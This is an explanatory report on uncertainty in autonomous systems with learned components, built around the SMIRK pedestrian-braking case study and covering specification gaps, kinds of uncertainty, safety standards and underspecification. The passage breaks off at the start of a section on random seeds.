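# Why autonomous systems that learn from data are uncertain in open, changing environments

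## Learned components, operating environments and kinds of uncertainty

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions without a person controlling each one. Examples include driverless cars, drones that inspect mines and underwater vehicles that follow pipelines. Some of these systems run entirely on rules written by engineers. Many newer ones contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data. A learned component can do things for which nobody has managed to write adequate rules, such as finding a person in a photograph. But its builders are less sure how it will behave, especially when the system moves from a closed test site to a public street. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) still call the assurance of autonomous systems, the work of giving people justified confidence in them,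 an unresolved issue.

### One image, from camera to brake

A driverless car might have a forward-facing camera and a learned component that finds pedestrians in the camera's images. Researchers had few open systems of this sort to study, so Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator, and published its code, requirements, data and safety argument (*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, 2022). Unlike the driverless car described here, SMIRK assists a human driver, can only brake, and has a radar as well as a camera. But it gets from image to braking in much the same way, and every step is documented.

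Suppose a woman walks onto a country road 50 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres per second. The radar registers an object. A short program divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision, here about 3.3 seconds. Because that is less than 4 seconds, the program passes the latest camera image to the pedestrian detector.

The image is 752 by 480 pixels. The detector is a neural network, a chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. This network has 191 layers of operations and about 7.5 million parameters. It divides the image into cells, computes boxes for each cell that may enclose a person, and gives each box a score between 0 and 1. A box with a score above 0.448 counts as a pedestrian.

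SMIRK runs two checks before it brakes. A second learned component compresses the image to about a thousand numbers and rebuilds it from them. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training data, so SMIRK rejects it. Then a few hand-written rules screen out implausible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the combined confidence is high enough, a final program applies the brakes at full power.

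*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes autonomous systems in general by the same cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. The detector belongs to the understanding step. If it makes an error, the car will brake when nobody is there or fail to brake for a person, even if the program that decides about braking has no faults.

### Training, testing and the input distribution

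Borg and colleagues set the detector's 7.5 million parameters by training rather than by hand. They started with an untrained network and a large set of images, each labelled with where the pedestrian really was. In each training step, a program takes eight images, computes the network's outputs, uses a loss function to measure how far they are from the labels, and shifts each parameter slightly to reduce the loss. If θ stands for all the parameters and L(θ) for the loss on those eight images, the program replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where the gradient ∇L(θ) gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η is a small step size. The program went through the training images ten times and produced a file of about 14 megabytes. Together with the network's fixed structure, this file determines the detector's output for every possible image, including those nobody has looked at.

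A network can fit its training images by relying on details specific to those images. Developers therefore keep a test set of labelled examples that they do not use in training. Borg and colleagues separated their data strictly. Of the eight walking figures in their simulator, three appeared in the development data, two others in the developers' own test data, and the remaining three (a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker) only in the final verification data, so the training images contained no children. Engineers from a separate company ran the final test, so the people who had tuned the model were not involved. The developers also kept frames from the same video together when they divided the development data, because successive frames are nearly identical and testing on a near-copy of a training image mostly measures memorization.

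Scoring a test also requires deciding how closely a detection must match its label to count as correct. Borg and colleagues divided the area shared by the detector's box and the true box by the total area the two boxes covered, and counted anything under 0.5 as an error. One of their examples scored 0.3 and so counted as a false detection, even though the box contained a pedestrian and braking would have been right on a collision course. A test score measures agreement with labels under a chosen measure, and showing that a car is safe takes further argument.

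It also matters which images arrive in use, and how often. The input distribution is the set of probabilities with which the possible inputs occur in operation. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, build it into their condition for an acceptably safe model M:

P( G(i, M(i)) holds, given that A(i) holds ) ≥ AC

Here i is an input that occurs with the probability it has in operation, A stands for the assumptions about the environment, G for the guarantees the output must meet, and AC for the agreed acceptable level of success. The probabilities matter because the same detector fails more often when difficult inputs are more common. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 20% at dusk. If 5% of pedestrians appear at dusk, it misses just under 2% overall; if 30% do, it misses 6.7%.

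Burton and Herd add that for driving nobody can characterise this distribution perfectly. The scenarios in the SMIRK data form a regular grid, with walking speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second and starting distances from 10 to 100 metres in steps of ten, and were not meant to characterise the distribution. A grid covers the space sensibly, but an average over it is not the probability of an error on a road.

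### A braking rule that a reviewer can trace

The time-to-collision rule is easier to inspect than the detector. The program divides distance by closing speed and compares the result with 4. A reviewer who wonders why SMIRK responded to an object 50 metres away can find the line of code and do the calculation by hand. Borg and colleagues took the threshold of 4 from an earlier pedestrian-braking design and checked it against braking distances at different speeds. The rule's weakness is that it assumes the car and object keep moving as they are, but the programmers wrote that assumption down.

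For the detector, the corresponding requirements are that it shall identify pedestrians irrespective of their upright pose, their size and their appearance. No line of code or group of parameters matches any of these requirements, so Borg and colleagues traced them to the data instead. A table in their specification links them, and all but two of the learned component's other requirements, to conditions on the images, such as including pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres. This traceability is valuable, but it extends only to the data from which the training program produced the parameters. Engineers can find out whether the parameters meet the requirements only by testing or analysing the finished network.

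The two also behave differently near their limits. In an illustration (not a measurement) from *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019), a detector assigns an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian. In the next video frame, which looks the same to a human eye, it assigns 26% to a pedestrian and 67% to a road sign. A hand-written rule can flip too, but anyone who has read the time-to-collision rule knows that it flips at exactly 4 seconds, whereas nobody knows all the places where the detector's answer changes. Borg and colleagues allowed for some flicker by requiring that, in 99% of five-image sequences, the detector miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one image.

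Without the learned component, the rule would brake for a traffic cone. Needless hard braking can kill people, and according to the hazard analysis for SMIRK, the driver would have no chance to counteract it. The car therefore has to distinguish pedestrians from other objects, but pedestrians are hard to define in terms of pixels. Burton and Herd describe a pedestrian as an emergent phenomenon from the perspective of an image made of pixel values, since people recognise one from the whole arrangement and could not find one by inspecting single pixels. Farrell and colleagues describe the choice between explicit rules and machine learning as a compromise, because systems built from explicit symbols and rules are often easier to understand and verify, while machine learning typically copes better with scale.

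### Who decides, and under what conditions

Autonomy here means the transfer of decisions from a person to a system. Burton and colleagues treat it as a spectrum, from advisory systems, which recommend an action that a person takes or refuses, to systems that both decide and act. For cars, engineers use a scale from SAE International, a standards body. SMIRK is at Level 1, driver assistance. At Level 3, the car drives itself on suitable roads, but a person must stay ready to take over. At Level 4, the car must manage its own fallback when something fails.

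Moving a learned component into a different system can change the risk even if the component itself stays the same. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. If the same detector were used in a car with no driver, that controllability rating would no longer hold.

An autonomous vehicle takes over more from the driver than the physical controls. McDermid and colleagues observe that people are good at pursuing loosely stated goals, such as driving from York to London, because they fill in the details on the way. Without a driver, designers have to specify those details in advance, and their specification will usually fall short of what people want. Burton and colleagues call this difference the semantic gap.

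Autonomy alone does not create this uncertainty. The Docklands Light Railway in London can run without drivers, and McDermid and colleagues count it among the autonomous railways with good safety records. Its environment is largely controlled, because physical barriers restrict human access to the tracks and a signalling system manages the traffic.

Road vehicles cannot be fenced off from everything around them, so their designers list the conditions in which a system should work, including road type, weather, speed and other traffic. This list is called the operational design domain, or ODD. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately very small. It covers single-lane asphalt roads with clear markings and a gravel shoulder, among open green fields, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. The car's top speed is 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who either stands still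 or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. Even this small domain led to a large safety case with 34 separate pieces of documentation.

An ODD sets the boundary of a system's operating conditions, while an input distribution describes how often different conditions occur within that boundary. Two towns can satisfy the same ODD but have very different numbers of children on the pavement. Conditions can also move outside the boundary, and McDermid and colleagues, who use the broader term "operational domain model" to cover robots and ships too, think it unrealistic to assume that a system always stays within its domain. A city street is an open context, which means that nobody can list all its relevant conditions in advance.

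### Where the uncertainty lies

"Uncertainty" has several technical meanings. Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003) give a broad one in *Defining Uncertainty*, written for scientists who use models to advise governments. They define uncertainty as "any departure from the unachievable ideal of complete determinism", or, more fully, of completely deterministic knowledge of the system in question. The definition covers both ignorance and chance. It also allows for new information to increase uncertainty, which Walker and colleagues stress can happen when the information reveals that a process is more complicated than people had thought.

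Burton and Herd adopt this definition and then ask where the uncertainty sits. Adapting an older taxonomy by Lovell, they name three locations:

- **The environment.** A woman stands at the kerb. She may step out or she may wait for a friend, and the best camera in the world will not settle it.
- **The observations.** The camera has a limited resolution and field of view, and its signal contains noise. Labels belong here too. If someone drew the box round a pedestrian carelessly, both training and testing inherit the mistake.
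- **The technical system.** Given a perfectly sharp image, the engineers may still not know what 7.5 million parameters will make of it.

The locations connect. A complicated street requires more sensors and a larger model, and each of these brings uncertainty of its own. Burton and Herd's main concern is a further layer that they call assurance uncertainty, a lack of confidence that the argument for a system's safety is complete and valid. They treat it as a kind of observation uncertainty, where the thing that people observe imperfectly is the system's own remaining weakness. (Walker and colleagues also speak of "locations", but they mean places within a model, such as its inputs, its structure and its parameters.)

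### Two planets, and a third

In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2020) explain the different kinds of uncertainty using a toy universe that contains only two planets. Each planet's mass is spread evenly, so a physicist can treat the planet as a single point.

A physicist can model this universe of planets well in two ways. With Newton's laws, and the planets' positions and velocities at one moment, she can calculate every later position. Alternatively, she can ignore the laws, record the planets' positions many times, and work out how often each planet appears in a given region of space. This statistical model gives only a probability for where a planet is at a particular instant. It leaves aleatory uncertainty, which is randomness that remains even when the probabilities are exactly right. This uncertainty depends on the choice of model, because the planets move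 just as regularly in both cases and the Newtonian model has no such randomness.

If the planets are lumpy, Newton's laws still hold, but a calculation that treats each planet as a point mass drifts away from the true orbits because it leaves out how the mass is distributed. This is epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that the physicist is aware of and could reduce by measuring the lumps and adding up the pull of every part on every other part. The statistical model also has epistemic uncertainty, since she has to estimate its probabilities from a limited number of sightings. If she finds a planet in some region in 30 of 100 independent sightings, she estimates the probability at 0.30, with a standard error of about 0.046. After 10,000 sightings at the same rate, the standard error falls to about 0.005. The probability itself stays near 0.30, so even with unlimited data she could not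 tell from this model where the planet is tonight.

Then a third planet makes the first two move in a way that neither model allows. Gansch and Adee call the possibility of such a thing ontological uncertainty, meaning complete ignorance of a relevant aspect that is missing from the model. Someone had to notice the discrepancy and rebuild the model, because measuring the two known planets more precisely would not have added the third to the equations.

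The pedestrian detector faces all three kinds of uncertainty. If one person in fifty at a certain crossing steps out without looking, the uncertainty about whether the next person will is aleatory. Uncertainty about how often the detector misses children is epistemic, and more test images of children would reduce it. Ontological uncertainty is harder to illustrate, because a case no longer counts once a designer can name it. SMIRK's requirements cover only people who are upright, and Borg and colleagues state that they did not design it for people sitting or lying on the road. That limit is serious, but it isn't ontological uncertainty because the designers know about it. Ontological uncertainty comes from cases that belong on the list of exclusions but that nobody has thought of.

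Many authors distinguish only two kinds of uncertainty. Gansch and Adee acknowledge that earlier work separated only aleatory from epistemic uncertainty, and Walker and colleagues recognise two "natures" of uncertainty, imperfect knowledge and inherent variability. Walker and colleagues put ignorance on a separate scale of levels, which runs from determinism through statistical uncertainty, scenario uncertainty (known possibilities without known probabilities) and recognised ignorance to total ignorance, where people do not know that they do not know. They also report that some writers use "ontological" for variability, which is nearly the reverse of Gansch and Adee's usage, so readers need to check its meaning in each source.

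Gansch and Adee use a third category, ontological uncertainty, because it requires different remedies. A component that outputs an uncertainty estimate, or a second sensor that covers for the first, helps with gaps that the designers foresaw. For unforeseen gaps, they expect more from monitoring the system in the field and correcting it. They concede that the boundary is blurred. Their own example shows why, since a small, distant third planet would disturb the orbits only slightly, and a sensible physicist would first blame the lumps. The size of an error therefore does not show which kind of uncertainty caused it. Uncertainty is ontological when nobody had the missing thing in mind, and the category is worth keeping as long as it is understood to depend on the people who build and check a system as much as on the system itself.

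Farrell and colleagues sort most of the difficulties in verifying autonomous systems into external ones, such as an unpredictable physical environment, and internal ones, which come from how engineers built the system. The internal difficulties correspond roughly to the claim that a learned component's function is implicit, meaning that nobody has stated it in full and it exists only in the data and the parameters. The external ones correspond roughly to the claim that nobody can anticipate all the contexts that will matter once the system is in use. These claims are separate. SMIRK, for example, has a learned detector but operates in an environment so simple that its designers could list nearly everything in it. The time-to-collision rule is fully explicit, but a car using it on a city street will still encounter pedestrians who suddenly start running.

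## What a learned component is supposed to do, and who has said so

A pedestrian detector's output can be an error relative to what people wanted or to what they wrote down, and the two often differ. It helps to separate three functions, each of which maps every input to an output. The intended function is what people want the component to do, including what they never wrote down. The specified function is the part of the intended function that the written requirements cover. The learned function is the mapping from images to boxes that the trained network computes.

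### A costume, a stretcher and a poster

The following three cases are hypothetical. In each, a company takes a detector like SMIRK's out of its simulator and installs it in a car that drives through a city. The company keeps the old requirement that the detector shall identify pedestrians irrespective of their upright pose, size and appearance.

A student in a foam dinosaur suit crosses the road. Everyone wants the car to brake for him, and the requirement also covers him because it applies regardless of appearance. But nobody in the training images wore a foam suit, so the network may output no box for him. The intended and specified functions agree here, but if the network misses him, the learned function differs from both.

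Two paramedics carry a patient across the street on a stretcher. The car must not hit the patient, but the requirement covers only upright people, so the specified function leaves out someone the intended function includes. Nobody knows what the learned function does with the patient until someone tests it. The network might draw a box around him anyway, in which case the component would do what people want even though it isn't required to.

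A bus shelter carries a life-size photograph of a woman, and because the road bends, the shelter is straight ahead of the car. The car should not brake hard for a photograph, and the requirement does not call for a box around it, since a photograph is not a pedestrian. But if the people who labelled the training images drew boxes around every human figure, including those in advertisements, then the training program adjusted the parameters to draw a box here too. The radar would not prevent the braking, because it would detect the shelter.

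Even the intended function can be unsettled, because two engineers who want a car that does not brake for posters may want different detectors. The one responsible for the braking program would like the detector to ignore posters. The other, who is writing a tracking program, may prefer it to report every human shape, so that her program can discard the ones that never move.

### The argument in steps

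Several writers on the safety of machine learning argue, in one form or another, that nobody has stated such a component's function in full. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Engineers use learning for tasks for which nobody can write an adequate rule.
2. Examples then take the place of the missing specification.
3. The examples are finite, and people selected and labelled them by standards that they did not fully write down.
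4. So nobody has stated the component's function in full.

The claim about rules has good support for perception. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. Following earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues, they suggest that such functions may be inherently unspecifiable. A car operates in a human world, so it has to recognise human categories. There is evidence that people can define these categories only partly by rules and also need examples.

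But people can sometimes specify what a program should achieve without being able to write the program. Nobody can write down the rules of excellent chess play, yet the definition of checkmate fits on a page, and a simple program can check whether a game ended in one. Engineers also sometimes train a network to reproduce a formula they already have, because the network runs faster, and they can then compare its outputs with the formula's as often as they like. The argument therefore requires a stronger premise, that nobody can write a condition for the right output that a conventional program could check. This seems to be true of deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, since the output has to be checked either by a person or by another learned component, which has the same problem.

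Salay and colleagues make much the same distinction in practical terms. They would let a standard require conventional programming for functions that engineers can specify completely. For perception, they recommend machine learning and want the standard to relax its requirement for a complete specification.

That demand comes from ISO 26262, the main standard for electrical and electronic faults in cars. Under it, engineers start from requirements, refine them step by step into code, and check each refinement against its specification. With a learned component, this process also has to account for the data. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe the data as a set of interpolation points. Each point pairs an input with its correct output, and the network has to fill in everything between the points. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*,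 propose formally treating test data as the requirements specification and training data as the design specification, and deciding in advance what each must contain. They observe that developers now usually collect one pool of data and split it, so no requirement determines what goes into the test set.

The examples replace the written requirements that would define "pedestrian" in terms of an array of 360,960 pixels. Salay and colleagues accept that engineers can still express high-level requirements, such as "identify pedestrians", completely and trace them to hazards. Engineers can also write requirements for the data, as SMIRK's developers did.

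Training examples are an odd kind of specification, because the finished component may violate them. Training can get stuck at a setting that no small change improves, although better settings exist elsewhere. Rueß and Burton point out that the resulting network's outputs may not match the examples that specify it. In a conventional program, a developer would call this a bug and look for the faulty line. But developers will often accept a detector that misses a few pedestrians in its training images, because forcing it to match every example can make it worse on new images.

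The examples are finite. Even if every pixel could only be black or white, a camera with SMIRK's resolution could produce 2^360,960 different images. Nearly all would be meaningless speckle, so the number exaggerates the difficulty. Rueß and Burton describe a fairer method, which divides the environment by features, such as day or night and wet or dry, and takes examples from every combination. With n yes-or-no features there are 2^n combinations, so twenty features give 1,048,576. They consider covering every combination impractical for many interesting environments, although they cite less demanding approximations.

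People therefore have to select the examples and label them. SMIRK's developers documented their selection of walking figures, but labelling choices are harder to recover. A person drawing boxes has to decide whether a pushchair belongs to the woman pushing it, and how to label a man when only one of his legs shows behind a van. A labelling guide can settle such questions, and a good one makes the specified function more complete. But a short guide cannot anticipate every image. When it does not cover one, the labeller decides on the spot, and the data do not include her reasons for drawing the box as she did.

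The argument therefore holds for perception, although the learned function is completely explicit in the sense that the network's structure and parameter file fix every output. Nobody can tell from reading the file how the detector will respond to a stretcher, and the file does not contain the intended function. Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, states that people can specify the expected behaviour of a data-driven component only in part and cannot assure that it will behave as expected in all cases.

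### The semantic gap

The semantic gap is the difference between a system's intended and specified functions, and it can arise without machine learning. In *How to Reach Complete Safety Requirement Refinement for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bergenhem and colleagues (2015) derived it from the driving task, which is partly defined implicitly. They wrote that the gap exists when people's implicit, ambiguous intentions are more diverse than the explicit, concrete specification. The gap makes it harder to argue that the safety requirements are complete and correct. They proposed refining the requirements in more steps and amending ISO 26262 to prescribe those steps.

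Burton and colleagues trace the semantic gap to three causes. The environment is too complicated and changeable for anyone to specify. The system is also complicated, and may change through its interactions with its surroundings. And people hand the system decisions that used to rest on human interpretation, ethical judgement and a sense of what the law requires. A car that ran entirely on hand-written rules could have a semantic gap for all three reasons.

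Burton and colleagues argue that learning from data only moves the difficulty of specifying the intended behaviour. If nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like, developers can collect pictures and let a training program find the pattern. They no longer have to derive a specification, but they do have to demonstrate that the learned behaviour meets the intent, which requires knowing what the intent is. A test set is of limited help because its labels record the intent only for the images it contains.

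Some of what a learned component is supposed to do may not have been decided yet. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) include competing objectives and different groups' views of tolerable risk among the sources of "specification uncertainty". A passenger with a bad neck and a parent outside a school may disagree about how confident a detector should be before the car brakes at full power. Setting a threshold, such as SMIRK's 0.448, decides this for both of them, whether or not they were consulted.

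Engineers can narrow the gap by limiting what the system has to do. Burton and colleagues describe cars that drive themselves only on certain stretches of motorway, in limited weather and without overtaking. This works, but it sacrifices the function that people originally wanted.

### Purpose, context and realisation

Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019), engineers at Bosch, give a more general account in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*. They picture the problem as a triangle whose corners are the purpose of a system, the context in which it has to fulfil that purpose, and the realisation, which is what engineers build. In their example, the purpose is autonomous driving on a motorway and the context is German motorways in daytime.

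They argue that in an open context nobody can describe any of the corners completely, and that every description of one corner depends on the other two. Posters are relevant only because the car has a camera. Metal structures beside the road may matter if it has a radar, and heat radiation may not matter until someone adds a sensor that responds to it. Engineers therefore cannot finish the list of relevant conditions before choosing the sensors.

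The purpose is hard to describe for a different reason. A developer who is shown the paramedics with the stretcher can say at once what the car should do, but she cannot list every such situation beforehand. She therefore writes an abstract requirement, which readers who picture different situations will understand differently. (This report calls the unwritten expectation the "intended" purpose and what people have expressed the "specified" purpose. Poddey and colleagues call them "aimed" and "intended", respectively.)

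This is also why Poddey and colleagues separate verification from validation. Verification checks a system against a description that is, at least in principle, complete. Validation must establish that the system is good enough for a purpose and context that nobody can fully describe. They write that validation would reduce to verification if an omniscient observer could mark every combination of purpose, context and realisation as valid or invalid. No such observer is available, so developers work with simplified models of all three.

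People turn a product idea into a finished car in many steps, each replacing a description with a more concrete one. Poddey and colleagues call such a step a deduction, even when it generalises from observations, as training does. Every deduction rests on assumptions. If an assumption is wrong, the new description no longer corresponds to the old one, and they call the difference a deductive gap. They use "semantic gap" for the kind of deductive gap that arises when people work with descriptions in words.

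In the detector's case, "do not run people over" becomes "identify upright pedestrians", which becomes a set of conditions on images, then a set of labelled images, and finally 7.5 million parameters. The first of these steps excludes the patient on the stretcher, and no later step can correct this because each one starts only from the description before it. To include him, someone has to redo the work from the first step.

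Testing may not reveal the loss, because test designers usually start from the same description as the system's designers. They test with upright pedestrians, the detector finds them, and everyone becomes more confident. Poddey and colleagues call this a misleading argument and consider it much more harmful than missing evidence. The flaw is also systematic, since a missing requirement affects every car built to the same specification, unlike a broken wire in a single car.

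Their remedy is to write down the assumptions behind each deduction, provide evidence for each assumption, and keep monitoring them after release. This is sensible, although developers can only write down the assumptions they notice.

### A contract with open terms

Burton and Herd, in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, write the task of a learned component as a safety contract:

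for every i in I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

This requires the output to satisfy the guarantee G whenever the assumptions A hold. It is the strict form of their condition for an acceptably safe model, which requires the output to satisfy G only "often enough". Applying it to the pedestrian detector shows where the difficulties are.

M is the trained network, and it is the one term that the engineers have in full.

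The set of inputs, I, is as hard to describe as the street, because each input has to include facts about the street as well as the image. Defining I as every array of 752 by 480 pixels would be simple but inadequate, since a woman and a photograph of a woman can produce the same pixels but require different outputs.

A contains the conditions under which the guarantee applies, and for a city the list has no obvious end. The contract is an implication, which counts as true whenever its first part is false, so engineers can make any contract easier to meet by assuming more. For example, if A includes the assumption that everybody is upright, then when a patient is lying in the road, the detector fulfils the contract whatever it outputs.

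G might require that every pedestrian within 80 metres has a box that overlaps the true box by at least half. But nobody can define "pedestrian" in pixels. Burton and Herd describe how engineers replace such a guarantee with measurable properties, each with a threshold, such as precision (the share of reported pedestrians that are real) and recall (the share of real pedestrians that the detector reports). Choosing the properties and thresholds is difficult, partly because engineers may discover which ones matter only during testing or operation. A detector could also meet every threshold and still violate G, because the link between the measured properties and the guarantee is a hypothesis.

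### Falling short without a fault

A car can therefore cause harm while every part is in working order. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers systems that are free of the faults addressed in ISO 26262 but still behave dangerously, for instance because they cannot perceive their surroundings correctly or are not robust to variations in sensor input. ISO notes that these causes are particularly relevant to machine learning.

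The standard divides the causes into specification insufficiencies and performance insufficiencies. Roughly, a specification insufficiency means the specified function falls short of the intended one, as with the stretcher. A performance insufficiency means the component does worse than its specification requires, as with the dinosaur suit. Burton and Herd name two typical performance insufficiencies of learned components: a lack of generalisation, where the component reacts unpredictably to previously unseen inputs, and a lack of robustness, where similar inputs lead to different outputs.

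When data serve as part of the specification, performance insufficiencies become harder to distinguish from specification insufficiencies. Suppose a detector misses a child, and the data requirements did not specify that training images should include children. Under the requirement to identify pedestrians regardless of size, this is a performance insufficiency. But the developers met their data requirements, so the miss can also be classed as a specification insufficiency. ISO allows this second reading because it recognises specification insufficiencies in individual electronic elements as well as in the whole vehicle. Developers who see only a performance problem may keep adjusting the network on the same images, when they need to change the data requirements and collect pictures of children.

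ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends this work to AI in series production vehicles. One clause covers how to derive safety requirements for AI and refine them to manage uncertainty. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which is to define the vocabulary for a new series of standards, was at an early stage in October 2026.

### Ordinary software has incomplete requirements too

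Burton and colleagues say that making a specification match the intent is already a general problem with complex systems, and that engineers have methods for it, from requirements reviews to statistically representative field tests. They think the problem is far harder in open environments and when systems take over more decisions, but this is a difference of degree.

Programmed and learned components also differ in how developers get from the requirement to the behaviour. A programmer has to write something for each case that her program distinguishes, so a reviewer can question the assumption in the time-to-collision rule. The detector's developers never made a decision about foam dinosaurs, so a reviewer has no such decision to question.

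Hand-written programs can also behave in ways that their programmers cannot predict, even when the code is readable. Rueß and Burton cite a NASA study of software that controlled a vehicle's acceleration. They report that several parts of the program accessed the sensor readings without coordination, and that the study concluded the software was untestable, so nobody could rule out unsafe control actions.

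Rueß and Burton distinguish problems caused by the difficulty of a task, which arise whatever technique engineers use, from problems caused by a particular technique. They put the semantic gap in the first group. The objection is therefore right that machine learning does not create the gap, but it does not show that developers of a learned component have anything as easy to review as the braking rule.

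### What people can still write down and check

A stronger objection is that engineers do not need a complete specification because they can write and check partial ones. Salay and colleagues suggest filtering out false detections using the fact that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet (about 2.7 metres) tall. SMIRK's rule against pedestrians in mid-air works the same way. A height filter would remove a giant figure on a billboard but not the life-size woman on the bus shelter, and it cannot recover people the detector misses. It would also discard a street performer on tall stilts, so even this simple rule has a small semantic gap.

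Other conditions need no definition of a pedestrian. A network N is locally ε-resilient at an image x, in Rueß and Burton's definition, if small changes to the image leave the output the same, or at least similar:

d(x, x′) < ε ⇒ N(x′) = N(x)

Here d measures the distance between two images and ε sets how large a change counts as small. A developer can check this condition without knowing the right answer for x, so a detector that misses the patient in every slightly altered version of an image still passes. Engineers also can't require the output to stay exactly the same under small changes to every possible image. A chain of small changes connects any image to any other, so a network that met this requirement would give the same answer for everything.

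Kuwajima and colleagues give an invented example of a requirement stated in terms of data. In it, 40% of the test data come from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights. The component must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles by day, and 85% of each by night. A car maker and a supplier could put this in a contract and check it, but the meaning of "pedestrian" would depend on whoever labelled the test images.

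Rueß and Burton also propose deriving the detector's requirements from the safety of the whole car. Let S be the set of safe states of the car and its surroundings. For a given braking program, engineers would work out which descriptions of a scene lead the program to actions that keep the car in S. These descriptions form the weakest precondition, wp(controller)(S), and the requirement on perception is:

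for every x in S: perception(x) ∈ wp(controller)(S)

A car travelling at 15 metres per second that brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared stops in 15²/(2 × 7.5) = 15 metres. If it covers another 5 metres before the brakes respond, the detector has to report a stationary woman in the road by the time she is 20 metres away. The detector may mistake her for a cyclist or draw the box around her too wide, as long as the program still brakes. The method therefore shows which errors are harmless, which a general definition of a pedestrian could not do.

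But x describes the real street, while perception(x) is the software's representation of it. Someone still has to show that the software reliably reports a real person at 20 metres, whatever she is wearing and whatever is behind her. Rueß and Burton present the method as an initial idea that needs testing on real systems.

The objection does weaken one possible conclusion from the argument, that safety requires someone to write out the whole intended function. Safety requires only guarantees strong enough to keep the risk acceptable, and partial specifications can contribute to these. Partial specifications still leave a good deal open, since two detectors could satisfy every condition described here and disagree about the student in the dinosaur suit.

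## Why many different functions fit the same data

Two detectors can give identical answers on every training and test image and still disagree about a student in a dinosaur suit. Researchers call this underspecification. Many different functions fit the data equally well, and the data do not determine which one the developers get.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define it for a pipeline, meaning the model structure, the training data and the training program together. Let P be the distribution that the training examples come from, and let

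R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

be the average loss of a function f on inputs X with correct labels Y from P. The pipeline is underspecified if it could return many functions with similar, nearly minimal values of R_P. A test on held-out examples from P estimates R_P, so it can show that a function is one of the good ones, but it cannot choose between them. This does little harm while the component meets only inputs from P. It matters under distribution shift, when the inputs in use differ from the data the developers had.

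### Thirty-two inputs, twenty labels

Suppose a toy pedestrian detector receives five yes-or-no features instead of an image: whether an object is upright, moves, has a face, is taller than a metre and stands on the road. People have labelled 20 of the 2^5 = 32 possible inputs as "pedestrian" or "not pedestrian". A function can give either answer for each of the other 12, so 2^12 = 4,096 functions agree with every label.

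Holding back some labels for a test does not change this. If the developer trains on 15 labels and tests on five, 2^17 = 131,072 functions fit the training labels, and the test leaves the same 4,096. Taking a vote among these functions does not help either, because on each unlabelled input exactly 2,048 of them output yes and 2,048 output no. Anything a learner gets right on the 12 unlabelled inputs comes from an assumption that connects them to the labelled ones.

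How much this matters depends on how often the 12 inputs occur. If together they make up 1% of the inputs the detector receives, even the worst of the 4,096 functions is right 99% of the time, and a test on 100 random inputs has about a 37% chance of finding none of its errors. On a route where they make up 30%, the worst function is wrong 30% of the time, while the best makes no errors.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, ran a larger version with real networks. They used seven yes-or-no features, which give 128 possible inputs, and labelled 64 of them. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit those labels. A learner that picked one of these functions at random did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs, but trained networks did much better when the target function was simple.

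The networks did better because they favour simple functions even before training. Mingard and colleagues drew random parameter values 100 million times and recorded which function the network computed each time. The probability of a function f fell off roughly as

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b are constants and K(f) measures how long a description f needs. The number of functions of complexity K grows as about 2^K, so a weaker preference would let the complex ones crowd out the rest. When the researchers widened the spread of the starting parameters, which weakens the preference, the networks still fitted all 64 labels but made more errors on simple targets. And even with the stronger preference, 1,000 random starts led to many different functions.

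The training procedure therefore partly determines which function the system learns. A developer may choose a spread of starting values to make training run smoothly, but this choice also affects how her detector handles unlabelled inputs.

A preference for simplicity helps only if the intended function is simple in the same sense. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that for problems that have resisted solution for decades, a simple answer that works on held-out data probably relies on superficial features. For example, the rule "upright with a face" would fit many street scenes, and it is simpler than any rule that excludes the woman pictured on the bus shelter.

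Hand-written models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic using a standard model in which β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. The pair β = 0.3, D = 10 gives a rate of 0.2 a day, and so does β = 0.7, D = 2. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. In the simulation, the forecast depended on the fitting program's starting value for D. Epidemiologists can resolve this by measuring how long patients stay infectious. Developers of an image network have nothing comparable to measure, because its parameters have no such plain meaning.

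### Same recipe, different random numbers

A random seed is a number that fixes a training program's random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Changing it is an easy way to look for other functions that fit the same data.

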